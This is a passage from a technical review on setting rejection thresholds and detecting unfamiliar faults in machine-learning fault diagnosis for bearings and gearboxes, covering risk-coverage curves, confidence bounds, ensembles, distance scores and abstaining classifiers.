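All these costs apply to maintenance decisions, so a plant whose sensor produces sixty windows a second doesn't lose 50,000 each time the model misjudges one. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) compares detectors by cost per window, but notes that real costs depend on when the first alarm comes and whether repeated alarms add anything. A plant should therefore combine the windows from, say, one hour into a single case before applying the cost rule.

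### Why the cost rule needs calibrated probabilities

The cost rule assumes that the model's confidence equals the fraction of diagnoses it gets right. Suppose an overconfident model assigns a confidence of 0.96 to a group of diagnoses, but only 85 percent of them are right. With the first set of costs, the expected loss is 200 per accepted case, so the rule accepts them all. The actual loss is 750 per case, against 300 for a review. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

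An underconfident classifier wastes engineers' time by referring diagnoses that are correct. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a classifier for surface defects in steel that refers an image to an inspector if its confidence is below 0.90. It classified all but two of 270 test images correctly (99.26 percent). If its confidence values were calibrated, more than a tenth of the referred images would be misclassified on average, so with two errors it would be expected to refer fewer than 20 images. An underconfident classifier with the same accuracy could refer far more. The paper calls the cutoff a prototype setting and recommends calibrating it on production data before factory use.

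*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls on, so the probabilities don't have to be accurate everywhere. If the rule accepts anything above 0.80, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

But accuracy may be hard to check near the threshold. The lower threshold in the unequal-cost example is a fault probability of 0.49 percent. A tester would expect about five faults among 1,000 test cases with that probability, but finding five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.2 percent. At 1.2 percent, accepting the case would cost more than twice as much as reviewing it.

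The consequences of a wrong diagnosis or a manual review may also be uncertain. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to quantify how bad an error or a handover would be. They start from a target error rate instead.

### Reading a threshold from a risk–coverage curve

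A risk–coverage curve shows the error rate on accepted cases at every possible coverage. It uses only the order of the scores, so the scores need not be calibrated. Building it takes labelled validation data, which played no part in training:

1. Run the model on every validation case and sort the cases from the lowest uncertainty score to the highest.
2. Accept the cases one by one in that order. After each one, calculate the coverage and the risk on the cases accepted so far.
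3. Plot risk against coverage, and keep the score of the last accepted case at each point. That score is the threshold.

The table does this for the earlier gearbox example, with 1,000 windows and 60 errors. It treats each window as a separate case to simplify the arithmetic and uses the first set of costs (5,000 per accepted error and 300 per review).

| Windows accepted | Threshold | Errors accepted | Risk on accepted cases (%) | Error rate among the windows just added (%) | Total cost |
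|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 165,000 |
| 700 | 0.04 | 9 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 135,000 |
| 800 | 0.06 | 14 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 130,000 |
| 900 | 0.20 | 27 | 3.0 | 13.0 | 165,000 |
| 950 | 0.36 | 41 | 4.3 | 28.0 | 220,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 60 | 6.0 | 38.0 | 300,000 |

Pugnana and colleagues distinguish two ways to use such a curve. A designer can set a target risk and take the highest coverage that meets it. A target of 3 percent gives a threshold of 0.20 and a coverage of 90 percent. Alternatively, the designer can fix the coverage and accept the resulting risk. If the engineer can review 200 of the 1,000 windows, the threshold is 0.06 and the risk is 1.8 percent.

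Because a risk target is an average, it can be met even when some decisions at the margin are expensive. Under the 3 percent target, the windows between positions 801 and 900 are accepted although 13 percent of them are wrong, more than twice the 6 percent at which a review pays for itself. Deferring those 100 windows as well would save 35,000. A plant that knows its costs should check the error rate among the last windows accepted as well as the overall risk.

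### A 3 percent target for bearings

Zhou and colleagues described this procedure for bearings in 2021. At the time, most studies chose the threshold using out-of-distribution examples, which a plant usually doesn't have. A risk–coverage curve requires only examples of the known faults.

They trained a Bayesian network on the same Ottawa recordings as their ordinary network, again without the ball defects. The network classified each window 100 times with different weights drawn from its distributions. From the 100 sets of probabilities, they calculated four uncertainty measures:

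- **Predictive entropy** is the entropy of the average probabilities.
- **Total standard deviation** combines the spread of the probabilities over all the classes.
- **Class-wise standard deviation** is the spread for whichever class varies most.
- **Class-wise range** is the largest gap between the highest and lowest probability that any one class received.

They built a curve for each measure on 19,686 validation windows. For a risk of 3 percent, the entropy threshold was 1.005. They also report an entropy of 1.814 for one random image. With four classes, this is possible only if the logarithms are to base 2, which gives a maximum of 2, because the maximum with natural logarithms is 1.386. On the base 2 scale, a window with its probability divided equally between two faults has an entropy of 1, so the system would accept a diagnosis with only an even chance of being correct. A stricter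 risk target of 0.5 percent lowers the entropy threshold to 0.325.

They then tested how well each measure separated familiar windows from unfamiliar ones, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar window has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

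| Measure | Threshold at 3% risk | Random noise | Unseen ball fault | Sensor offset | Sensor drift | Exaggerated signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 1.005 | 0.999 | 0.895 | 0.905 | 0.862 | 0.823 |
| Total standard deviation | 0.253 | 0.999 | 0.877 | 0.950 | 0.908 | 0.896 |
| Class-wise standard deviation | 0.179 | 0.999 | 0.877 | 0.950 | 0.908 | 0.896 |
| Class-wise range | 0.792 | 0.994 | 0.865 | 0.953 | 0.915 | 0.907 |

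All four measures flagged every random image at each of the seven risk levels that Zhou and colleagues tried, from 0.5 to 3.5 percent. The ball fault was harder to flag because it resembles the known faults, and its scores overlapped heavily with theirs. An AUROC of 0.895 means that when a familiar window was paired with a ball-fault window, the familiar one had the higher score about one time in ten. Results on random noise are therefore a poor guide to how a system will handle a new fault.

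The measure with the best AUROC was not the best at every threshold. For the ball fault, entropy had the highest AUROC and class-wise range the lowest. But at low risk levels, class-wise range let through the smallest share of ball-fault windows, and entropy did better only above 2.5 percent. Because AUROC summarises all thresholds and a working system uses only one, a designer should compare the measures at the threshold the plant will use.

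Part of the advantage of class-wise range came from extra reviews, because at the same risk level it also deferred more of the familiar windows than the other measures. Comparing the measures at an equal number of reviews would show which makes better use of the engineer's time.

The 3 percent covers only errors on the known conditions. Zhou and colleagues argue that it also reflects the danger from unknown faults, since a higher threshold lets through more of both. They are right that both increase, but their argument doesn't establish how many unknown faults the system will accept. The 3 percent may also underestimate errors on the known conditions, because the training and validation windows came from the same recordings.

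### Fixing the coverage: medical-device reports

Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, chose a coverage of about 90 percent and measured the risk that resulted. Their network learns to defer during training. It has one extra output, the reservation, and for a case whose true class is $j$ the training maximises

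$$\log\left(k\,p_j + p_{\text{res}}\right)$$

where $p_j$ is the probability assigned to the true class and $p_{\text{res}}$ the share placed on the reservation. The formula works like a bet: a stake on the right class pays $k$ times its value, a stake on a wrong class is lost, and the reservation returns the stake. They prove that if $k$ is below 1, the best strategy is to reserve everything, and if $k$ exceeds the number of classes, it is never to reserve. Useful values lie in between.

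They tested the method on 266,170 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about problems with medical devices, sorted into malfunction, injury, serious injury and death. They also simulated a soldering process with three outcomes (no defect, an open circuit or a solder bridge) and a harder version in which the classes overlap more. The last two columns below convert their accuracy figures into errors, assuming a coverage of exactly 90 percent.

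| Data | Accuracy without deferral (%) | Accuracy on accepted cases (%) | Errors per 1,000 without deferral | Errors among the 900 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device reports | 94.68 | 97.23 | 53 | 25 |
| Simulated soldering | 95.10 | 98.17 | 49 | 16 |
| Simulated soldering, more overlap | 87.59 | 89.94 | 124 | 91 |

Butt and colleagues report that the error rate fell by 48, 63 and 19 percent respectively. Deferring 100 cases removed about 30 errors each time, and the percentage reduction was much smaller on the hard data mainly because that version started with more errors. On the device reports, reducing coverage to about 70 percent gave almost perfect accuracy but required three times as many reviews.

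The study is weaker evidence about inspecting parts than its title suggests. The real data are written reports, so the network classified the severity of an event from text, not from a device. The labels separating serious injuries from basic ones were based on keywords in the same reports, although Butt and colleagues removed sentences that closely matched the labels. Near-duplicate reports of one event may also appear in both the training and test data. No human reviewed the deferred cases, so the study measures how many errors were deferred, not how many an inspector would correct.

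Overall accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Of the reports, 1,801, or 0.7 percent, concerned a death. A system could misjudge all of them and still be 99 percent accurate, so a plant where some errors do more harm than others needs a separate risk figure for each class.

### Why a threshold can miss its target

A threshold that gives 3 percent risk on validation data may give a higher risk in use, even if the machines and faults stay the same. The validation cases are a limited sample, and by chance they may contain fewer errors than usual. The problem is worse when a designer tries many thresholds and keeps the highest one that meets the target, because that threshold will tend to be one that passed by luck.

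*UBMF* (2025) tested a fault-diagnosis system on five bearing and gearbox datasets. The system filtered out uncertain cases, aiming for accuracies of 70, 80 and 90 percent on the rest. It met the target in 13 of the 15 tests. In the other two, accuracy was 68.0 percent against a target of 70 and 87.7 percent against a target of 90.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often thresholds read straight from validation data lead to a risk above the target. In simulations with 200 validation cases and a risk target of 5 percent, this happened in 49 to 73 percent of trials. They also used recordings of seven kinds of machine, including bearings, gearboxes, fans and valves, and counted missed abnormal sounds as errors. The risk exceeded its targets in 20 to 68 percent of random splits of those data.

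A confidence bound corrects for the limited sample. Suppose the system accepts $m$ validation cases and gets $x$ of them wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv use the bound $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{x} \binom{m}{j}\, b^{\,j}\,(1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $x$ or fewer errors if the true risk were $b$. With $\delta = 0.05$, a true risk above $b$ would produce $x$ or fewer errors less than 5 percent of the time. The designer then requires the bound, rather than the observed risk, to meet the target.

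In the gearbox example, the threshold of 0.20 accepted 900 windows with 27 errors. The observed risk was 3.0 percent, but the upper bound on the risk was 4.1 percent, so this threshold fails a 3 percent target. The threshold of 0.06 accepted 800 windows with 14 errors and meets the target, because the upper bound was 2.7 percent.

That calculation is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. If the designer checks all six thresholds in the table, it is more likely that one will pass by chance. A simple correction is to divide $\delta$ by six. The bound at 0.06 then rises to 3.2 percent and fails, so the threshold drops to 0.04, where the bound is 2.7 percent. This guarantee requires 200 more reviews per 1,000 windows than the threshold read directly from the curve.

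Small samples may not support any threshold. With no errors, the formula reduces to $(1-b)^m = \delta$, so establishing a risk below 3 percent with 95 percent confidence requires at least 99 accepted cases. Zhou and Wang treated each of their 200 validation scores as a possible threshold and allowed a 10 percent chance of failure. For a 5 percent target, they needed 149 accepted cases without an error. In their simulations with a 10 percent error rate, thresholds set with the bound met that target but accepted less than 1 percent of cases on average. Thresholds set without a bound accepted 85 percent and missed the target about half the time.

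The bound is much less restrictive with more data. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a search that checks only about a dozen thresholds. For a target error rate of 2 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence, their system accepted 84.7 percent of new images and misclassified 1.5 percent of those it accepted.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tests the effect of having fewer cases, using the same kind of image. The procedure fixes the candidate thresholds on separate data, computes a risk bound for each, and corrects for all 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. It then selects the threshold that accepts the most cases among those whose bound meets the target. With 1,000 labelled images and a target of 5 percent, an entropy threshold accepted 84.8 percent of the test images, with an observed risk of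 2.05 percent. With 250 images, no threshold met the target for a score based on distances between the network's internal features. Gogulapati recommends reporting the target, the bound and the observed risk separately. The observed risk was measured on one test set and may differ on other data.

A bound on risk is less useful when the uncertainty score is poor. On the machine recordings, the scores had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.65 for telling abnormal sounds from normal ones. For risk targets of up to 20 percent, every threshold with a bound sent almost all recordings to manual review.

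### New machines and changed conditions

The bound assumes that the validation cases and future cases are independent draws from the same source. Windows from one recording resemble each other, so 1,000 windows from ten bearings contain much less information than 1,000 windows that each come from a different bearing. The formula counts the windows from ten bearings as 1,000 independent cases, which makes the bound too low.

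It also fails when the machines change. Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of cases with different error rates and chose the threshold on three of them. On the other three, the risk at thresholds set with the binomial bound exceeded a 10 percent target in 27 percent of trials, although the method should fail in at most 10 percent. When they mixed all six groups in both validation and test data, the risk never exceeded the target. With the machine recordings, nearly all the failures came from the valves, whose abnormal sounds were the hardest to detect. For one scoring method with a 40 percent target, the risk was too high in 63 percent of the trials where the new machines included valves, and in none of the other trials.

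In the simulation, calculating a threshold for each known group and using the strictest one almost eliminated the failures at the 10 percent target, but coverage fell from 62 percent to 2 percent.

A change in how common faults are is one of the easier changes to handle. A test rig may produce as many faulty windows as healthy ones, while a working plant has very few faults. A system that misjudges 5 percent of faulty windows and 1 percent of healthy ones has an overall error rate of 3 percent on the rig. If only one window in a hundred is faulty, the overall rate falls to about 1 percent, although the system still misses the same share of faults. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) sets a separate limit for each kind of error. Both limits hold when the proportions change, as long as the signals within each class stay the same.

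If the operating conditions change in a known way, such as more hours at high speed, the designer can give more weight to the validation cases that resemble the new conditions. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) analyses this approach and warns that large weights may require a larger sample. Reweighting can't help with conditions missing from the validation data.

*Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* reports an experiment in which models trained on bearings turning at 600 and 800 revolutions per minute were tested at 1,000. Accuracy was 40.6 percent, lower than the 50.0 percent they would have scored by calling every window healthy. Wrong diagnoses had higher entropy on average, but low-entropy diagnoses were still not safe to accept. Of these, 28 percent were wrong when the models in the ensemble agreed, and 64 percent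 were wrong when they disagreed.

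## Faults and conditions missing from the training data

Engineers who set a threshold on known faults control the error rate only for those faults. To catch a new fault or operating condition, the system needs a score that rises when a window of the signal is unlike the training data. Whether the score rises depends on how the signal has changed and which signal features the network uses.

### How the signal changes

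A new fault may produce an unfamiliar pattern or a combination of familiar ones. A cracked cage produces a slow rhythm that is absent from the usual bearing classes. Pits on both races produce two rhythms at once, which the network may have learned separately.

A new speed changes the timing of every pattern. In a typical small ball bearing, the balls strike a pit in the outer race about 3.6 times per turn of the shaft and a pit in the inner race about 5.4 times. At 1,800 revolutions per minute, an outer-race pit therefore causes about 108 impacts a second, the same as an inner-race pit at 1,200. A network that was trained only at 1,200 and relies on the impact rate will mistake the outer-race fault for an inner-race one. The two signals still differ, because an inner-race pit moves in and out of the loaded side of the bearing, so its impacts grow and fade with each turn. But training at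 a single speed did not require the network to learn that difference, because the impact rate was enough to tell the two faults apart.

A new load mainly changes the strength of the vibration. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) tests a fault detector at loads of 0, 2 and 4 newton-metres. With all three loads in the training data, the detector was right on 98.9 percent of windows at 2 newton-metres. This figure fell to 94.1 percent when the training data lacked the 2 newton-metre load, and to 83.3 percent when it also lacked the 4 newton-metre load.

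Even 83.3 percent overstates the detector's performance, because most of the test windows contained a fault. The precision and recall in the same results imply that about 89 percent of the healthy windows at 2 newton-metres set off a false alarm, compared with about a quarter when the training data included all loads.

Noise fills the quiet gaps between the impacts from a small pit, so a damaged bearing can look healthy. A failed sensor changes the signal even though the machine hasn't changed, and common preprocessing can hide the failure. Software often rescales each window to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which removes a constant offset and amplifies the faint electrical noise from a disconnected sensor until it is as strong as real vibration. Checking the raw signal level before rescaling can catch both problems.

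### Why the network can stay confident

A network learns features that separate its training classes, but these features may not separate other classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained to distinguish cars from trucks. It may confidently classify a dog as a truck if the dog shares some of the features that distinguish trucks from cars. Its training did not require it to learn features that distinguish dogs from both.

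The last layer can increase the network's confidence in the error. Its raw outputs are weighted sums of the features, so they keep growing when a feature goes beyond its range in the training data. Suppose a network has two classes, and its output for an inner-race fault exceeds its output for an outer-race fault by $2s$, where $s$ is a feature that stays between −1 and 1 in training. At $s = 1$, the network's predicted probability of an inner-race fault is 0.88. For a new fault with $s = 5$, far outside the training range, the predicted probability is 0.99995.

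Li, Lu and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about which known label applies differs from uncertainty about whether any known label applies, so a score designed to measure one may not measure the other.

### Disagreement in an ensemble

Disagreement between the models in an ensemble can reveal a new fault. *Out-of-distribution detection-assisted trustworthy machinery fault diagnosis approach* (Han and Li, 2022) applied this idea to machine faults absent from the training data. In the speed example above, however, five networks that all use the impact rate would agree on the wrong race.

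Jalayer and colleagues compared four models on the Case Western bearings: dropout sampling, a Bayesian network, an ordinary ensemble and a mixed ensemble, whose members are not all alike. In each of six tests, they left one bearing class out of training, then measured how many windows of that class each model flagged as unfamiliar and how many windows of the other classes it flagged by mistake.

They used two thresholds. The interquartile rule, which they took from Han and Li, needs only the uncertainty scores of familiar windows:

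$$t_{\text{IQR}} = Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

A quarter of the familiar scores lie below $Q_1$ and a quarter lie above $Q_3$. If $Q_1$ is 0.02 and $Q_3$ is 0.10, the threshold is 0.22.

The other rule picks the threshold with the highest F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed hidden-class windows and false flags:

$$t_{F1} = \arg\max_t \; \frac{2\,TP(t)}{2\,TP(t) + FP(t) + FN(t)}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of hidden-class windows above the threshold, $FP$ the number of familiar windows above it, and $FN$ the number of hidden-class windows below it.

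The mixed ensemble flagged 97.5 percent of hidden-class windows and 10.3 percent of familiar ones under the interquartile rule, averaged over the six tests. Under the F1 rule, it flagged 89.1 percent and 1.8 percent. All four models detected a substantial share of the hidden-class windows on average, and the ensembles did best under either rule.

The interquartile rule's false flags probably arise because uncertainty scores tend to cluster near zero with a long upper tail. The rule therefore flags many more familiar windows than the roughly 0.35 percent it would flag if the scores followed a normal distribution.

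The F1 rule looks better on familiar windows, but Jalayer and colleagues tuned it on validation examples of the same hidden class they used in the test. A plant can't do this for a fault it has never recorded, so the 89.1 and 1.8 percent show what the ensemble could achieve if someone already knew where to put the threshold. The 97.5 and 10.3 percent are the better guide for a plant, because the interquartile rule needs no examples of the new fault.

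The F1 threshold also depends on how common the hidden class is in the tuning data. With equal numbers of hidden and familiar windows, the interquartile rule's flag rates would give an F1 score of 0.938, slightly above the 0.933 from the F1 rule's own rates. With five familiar windows for every hidden one, the interquartile rule would score 0.783 and the F1 rule 0.900. New faults are far rarer in service than in either mix, so a threshold tuned on a balanced sample would be too low to give the best F1 score there.

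New faults are rare in practice, so most flags would be false under either rule. Suppose 10 of 10,000 windows come from a new fault. The interquartile rule would flag about 10 of them and about 1,029 familiar windows, while the F1 rule would flag about 9 of them and about 180 familiar windows. A lasting fault should still stand out, because it would produce an almost unbroken run of flags, while false flags would be more scattered.

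The rates for familiar windows are probably lower than they would be on a new machine. Jalayer and colleagues divided their overlapping windows at random between training and testing, and a network will seldom flag a near-copy of a training window as unfamiliar. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) recommends splitting by bearing, so that no bearing appears in both training and test data. This leaves fewer bearings to train on, so the results will usually look worse.

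In separate tests with noise, Jalayer and colleagues found that the models detected strong noise much more easily than slight noise. The ensembles again did best, and their performance fell least when the noise was slight.

### Distance from the training data

A system can also measure how far a window lies from the training examples. It usually does this with the features that the network computes just before its last layer, because two raw recordings of the same fault can differ at almost every sample. The most common measure is the Mahalanobis distance. For a window with features $h$, its square is

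$$d^2 = \min_c \; (h - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h - \mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary within classes. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ expresses each difference relative to the normal variation. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another 0.1, and the two vary independently, a difference of 1 counts as a distance of 1 in the first and 10 in the second.

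A single average can misrepresent a class. Li and colleagues show that, in process plants, the same fault can form separate clusters in different operating modes. Suppose a fault's windows cluster around 0 in one mode and 10 in another, each within a distance of 1. Their average is 5, so the distance threshold must be at least 6 to accept them all. A new fault at 5 would be at distance zero from this average and look familiar. With a separate centre for each cluster, the threshold could be 1, and the new fault would be rejected because it is 5 away from the nearest centre.

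The method finds the clusters without labels for the operating mode. To set the limit, it fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances among correctly diagnosed training windows. The fitted curve converts the distance of a new window into a rejection probability. The method uses the edge of the known class, where the decision matters, and needs no examples of new faults.

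One distance limit may still accept a window that lies between two known classes. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) therefore combines two rules. If $d_1$ is the distance to the nearest class and $d_2$ the distance to the next nearest, the system calls the window unknown when

$$\frac{d_1}{d_2} > \tau \qquad \text{or} \qquad d_1 > \kappa\,\sigma$$

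where $\sigma$ is the usual spread of the nearest class, and $\tau$ and $\kappa$ are limits that the designer sets. Distances of 2.0 and 2.2 give a ratio of 0.91, so with $\tau = 0.8$ the window is unknown even if it is close to both classes. Distances of 20 and 60 give a ratio of only 0.33, but the second rule can still reject the window for being far from everything.

The unknown class in those experiments combines faults that appear separately in the training data. A designer may be able to avoid this kind of unknown by replacing the single list of classes with a yes-or-no output for each fault type, as *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* does. The network can then report an inner-race and an outer-race fault at the same time.

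No distance rule can detect a new fault if the network's features for it are the same as for a known fault. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. In larger networks, using only the most relevant combinations of features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one kind of new image made detection of other kinds worse, so choosing them would require examples of the new kind in advance.

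### A distance-aware gearbox model

Another option is to train the network so that windows far apart in the signal stay far apart in its features. Zhou and Zhao (2024), in *A distance-aware approach for reliable out-of-distribution detection*, took this approach with a wind-turbine gearbox on a test bench. To preserve distances, they used spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. They also replaced the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. Unlike an ensemble, the network needs only one run per window.

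The network was trained on a healthy gear and three gear faults: a chipped tooth, a missing tooth and surface wear. The unfamiliar cases were a bearing fault, a fault in the generator's stator winding, and both together, with 48 windows recorded for each. The threshold for flagging a window was set with the interquartile rule. The network flagged every unfamiliar window and 7 of the 192 familiar ones (3.65 percent).

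This is a strong result for a threshold set without examples of the new faults, but the test was small and fairly easy. Even if the 48 windows were independent, zero misses would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6 percent. The new faults were in different components from the gear faults in training, so they may have been easier to recognise than another kind of tooth damage. Zhou and Zhao also set the threshold on the familiar test windows, so the 3.65 percent is not an independent estimate.

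They then added noise to familiar recordings and counted every noisy window as unfamiliar:

| Signal-to-noise ratio (decibels) | Noise power relative to signal | Noisy windows accepted, out of 48 | Share accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 times | 43 | 89.6 |
| 5 | 0.3 times | 37 | 77.1 |
| 0 | equal | 28 | 58.3 |
| −5 | 3.2 times | 0 | 0 |
| −10 | 10 times | 0 | 0 |

The system still accepted more than half the windows when the noise was as strong as the signal. The danger depends on how many of those windows it diagnosed correctly, which these figures don't include. An engineer doesn't need to review a slightly noisy window that the system diagnosed correctly. A better test would count the wrong diagnoses among the accepted windows at each noise level.

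### Training a network to abstain

A network can instead learn an extra class for unknown faults, but the designer must supply training examples for this class without any recordings of it. Wei (2024), in *Fault Diagnosis of Wind Turbine Gearboxes Based on Transfer Learning*, makes them from the known recordings. Some are the sum of signals from two different faults, and others are healthy signals with random spikes added to imitate the impacts that many faults cause.

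Wei's evidential abstaining classifier combines this extra class with an evidential network. It labels a window unknown when the extra class scores highest or when the entropy exceeds 80 percent of its maximum. The method also penalises large weights in the layer that produces the evidence, which should concentrate the evidence on a few classes.

Wei tested it on two planetary gearboxes, one with gear faults and the other with bearing faults. Each of the ten tasks left one fault class out of the training data, and two of them also changed the speed or the load between training and testing. All the models compared had an option to abstain and an entropy threshold. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, counting "unknown" as correct for the missing fault.

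| Model | Average of ten tasks | New speed | New load | Hardest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80.9 | 74.6 | 80.9 | 57.6 |
| Ordinary network, synthetic unknowns | 81.8 | 79.9 | 79.8 | 51.4 |
| Evidential network | 75.0 | 73.8 | 79.5 | 47.3 |
| Evidential network, synthetic unknowns | 83.7 | 79.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Full method | 86.9 | 87.4 | 83.3 | 53.2 |
| Full method, real signals from another machine as unknowns | 79.0 | 78.3 | 79.9 | 47.5 |

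The hidden fault made up a fifth of each test, so a network that diagnosed every familiar window correctly but never recognised the hidden fault would score 80 percent. The ordinary network's average is close to that, and the full method's is about seven points higher. The synthetic examples worked better than real healthy recordings from the other gearbox, perhaps because the recordings were too different from the hidden faults to be useful.

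The hardest task left an outer-race fault in the input-shaft bearing out of the training data. The full method scored 53.2 percent, so even if the network missed every window with the new fault, it must also have got at least a third of the familiar windows wrong.

In another task, the full method scored 95.6 percent but classified 22 percent of the hidden-fault windows as healthy. Without the entropy threshold, it classified 60 percent of them as healthy, so the extra class alone was not enough. The best threshold was 58 percent of the maximum entropy in one task and 86 percent in another, and Wei could identify these values only from the test results.

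An abstaining network depends on the designer's guess about what new faults look like. Training on mixed signals should help it recognise combined faults, and training on spikes should help it recognise damage that causes impacts. A fault that causes a smooth change, such as slow wear, resembles neither. Li, Lu and colleagues make the same objection to adding an "unseen" class in general, because the network learns to recognise the examples supplied for that class, which may not resemble the cases that come up later.

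### When the system flags almost everything

In *Dual-Branch Fusion Framework with Graph Attention Networks for Compound Fault Diagnosis*, Mubarak, Gebremariam and colleagues (2026) tested a diagnostic system on a half-scale model of a subway train's drive. The system combines measurements from the motor, the gearbox and the two axle boxes to diagnose both single and simultaneous faults. The training data covered 22 health states, with only three recordings per state. The 252 test cases came from operating conditions deliberately left out of the training data.

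The system accepted a diagnosis if its highest class probability was at least 0.50. It accepted 30 cases and marked 218, or 86.5 percent, as low-confidence. A separate check for unfamiliar inputs marked the other four as unknown. Mubarak and colleagues call the high rate a safety feature, because each flag prompts an engineer to check a case that the system might otherwise have misdiagnosed.

The results don't establish that the flags were right. The test cases had no labels, so nobody could calculate the error rate among either the flagged or the accepted cases. The paper's figures also conflict. They give 71 apparently healthy cases a confidence of 0.55 to 0.60, but only 30 cases in total reached 0.50.

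The results of the check for unfamiliar inputs are also hard to interpret. Mubarak and colleagues trained it on healthy cases only, so it should reject most faulty ones. But it rejected only four cases, and the classifier labelled 181 as faulty. Either its boundary was too loose to detect much, or many of those fault labels were wrong.

A high flag rate is a proper warning if the flagged diagnoses are often wrong. Suppose 130 of the 218 low-confidence diagnoses were wrong and only one of the 30 accepted ones was. The system would have been right to flag them, because more than half of all 248 diagnoses were wrong. Now suppose 15 of the 218 were wrong and two of the 30. The error rate would be about 7 percent in both groups, so the flags would not help engineers decide which diagnoses to trust, and they would review 203 correct ones. A plant can tell these situations apart by establishing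 the machine's true condition for a random sample of diagnoses from each group.

A change of conditions alone does not justify so many flags. Mubarak and colleagues report that the same system correctly diagnosed 96.4 percent of cases on the Case Western bearings after the motor load changed. Flagging most of those cases would have wasted nearly all the reviews.

Even when the flags are justified, a system that decides only 12 percent of cases is of little use for automatic diagnosis under those conditions. Flagging every case for an engineer would be safer and would require no model. The low-confidence diagnoses may still help an engineer decide where to look first, if the true fault is usually near the top of the list. If it isn't, the plant should stop using the model under the new conditions until it has recordings from them.

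A sudden rise in flags across many machines usually points to a shared cause, such as a new production schedule or a change in the recording equipment. Logs of speed and load can help distinguish a shared cause from a new fault in one machine, but the uncertainty score often can't. *An uncertainty decomposition-based automated out-of-distribution detection framework* (2025) says that existing Bayesian methods have difficulty distinguishing between types of anomaly, among other weaknesses.

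### How well a hidden class imitates a new fault

Leaving a known fault class out of the training data is the most practical way to test whether a system detects new faults, because researchers need recordings of a fault to measure how often the system detects it. Zhou and colleagues did this in their earlier test with unseen ball faults. But a class left out this way can be easier or harder to detect than a fault no one has seen before.

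A fault class left out of the training data can be easier to detect because of differences that have nothing to do with the fault. On many test rigs, each fault class comes from its own separately mounted bearing. A detector that flags every bearing absent from its training data would therefore catch every hidden class. If windows were split randomly between training and test sets, it would also raise no false flags, because all the test windows from known classes would come from training bearings. In a factory, it would flag every replacement bearing, including the healthy ones. Researchers can check for this by testing the detector on a new bearing whose condition is in the training data. A good detector should accept most of that bearing's windows.

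Test-rig faults are also usually at full size when recording begins. Someone cuts a pit of a fixed size into a bearing race, while natural damage starts small and grows. The first signal windows from a new fault in service may look almost the same as healthy ones, so a test with a full-size pit doesn't measure how soon the detector would respond to natural damage.

A hidden class can be harder to detect if close relatives remain in the training data. Jalayer and colleagues treated outer-race faults at three positions as separate classes. When one of these is hidden, the network still trains on the same kind of damage at the other two positions. Missing the hidden class may do little harm in this case, because a diagnosis of an outer-race fault at the wrong position would still lead someone to replace the bearing. Labelling a hidden ball fault as healthy would be much worse. Test results should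 therefore include the label each missed window received, as well as the number of missed windows.

Researchers can make the test more realistic by hiding whole families of faults, such as all outer-race damage, and by using different hidden classes for tuning and testing. For instance, an F1 threshold tuned on hidden ball faults could be tested on hidden inner-race faults. In a 2023 competition on gear pitting, the test data included operating conditions and levels of damage absent from training. Vaerenberg et al. prepared for this by building validation sets to estimate performance on unseen data before they had any results from the real test.

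## Giving the engineer a short list of possible faults

A prediction set is a list of possible faults built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95 percent of the time. It shows the engineer which other faults are plausible, which a single diagnosis with an uncertainty score doesn't. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which works with any trained network. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research team developed the method in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025).

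### From calibration cases to a list

The method needs calibration cases, which are labelled windows that played no part in training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe these steps:

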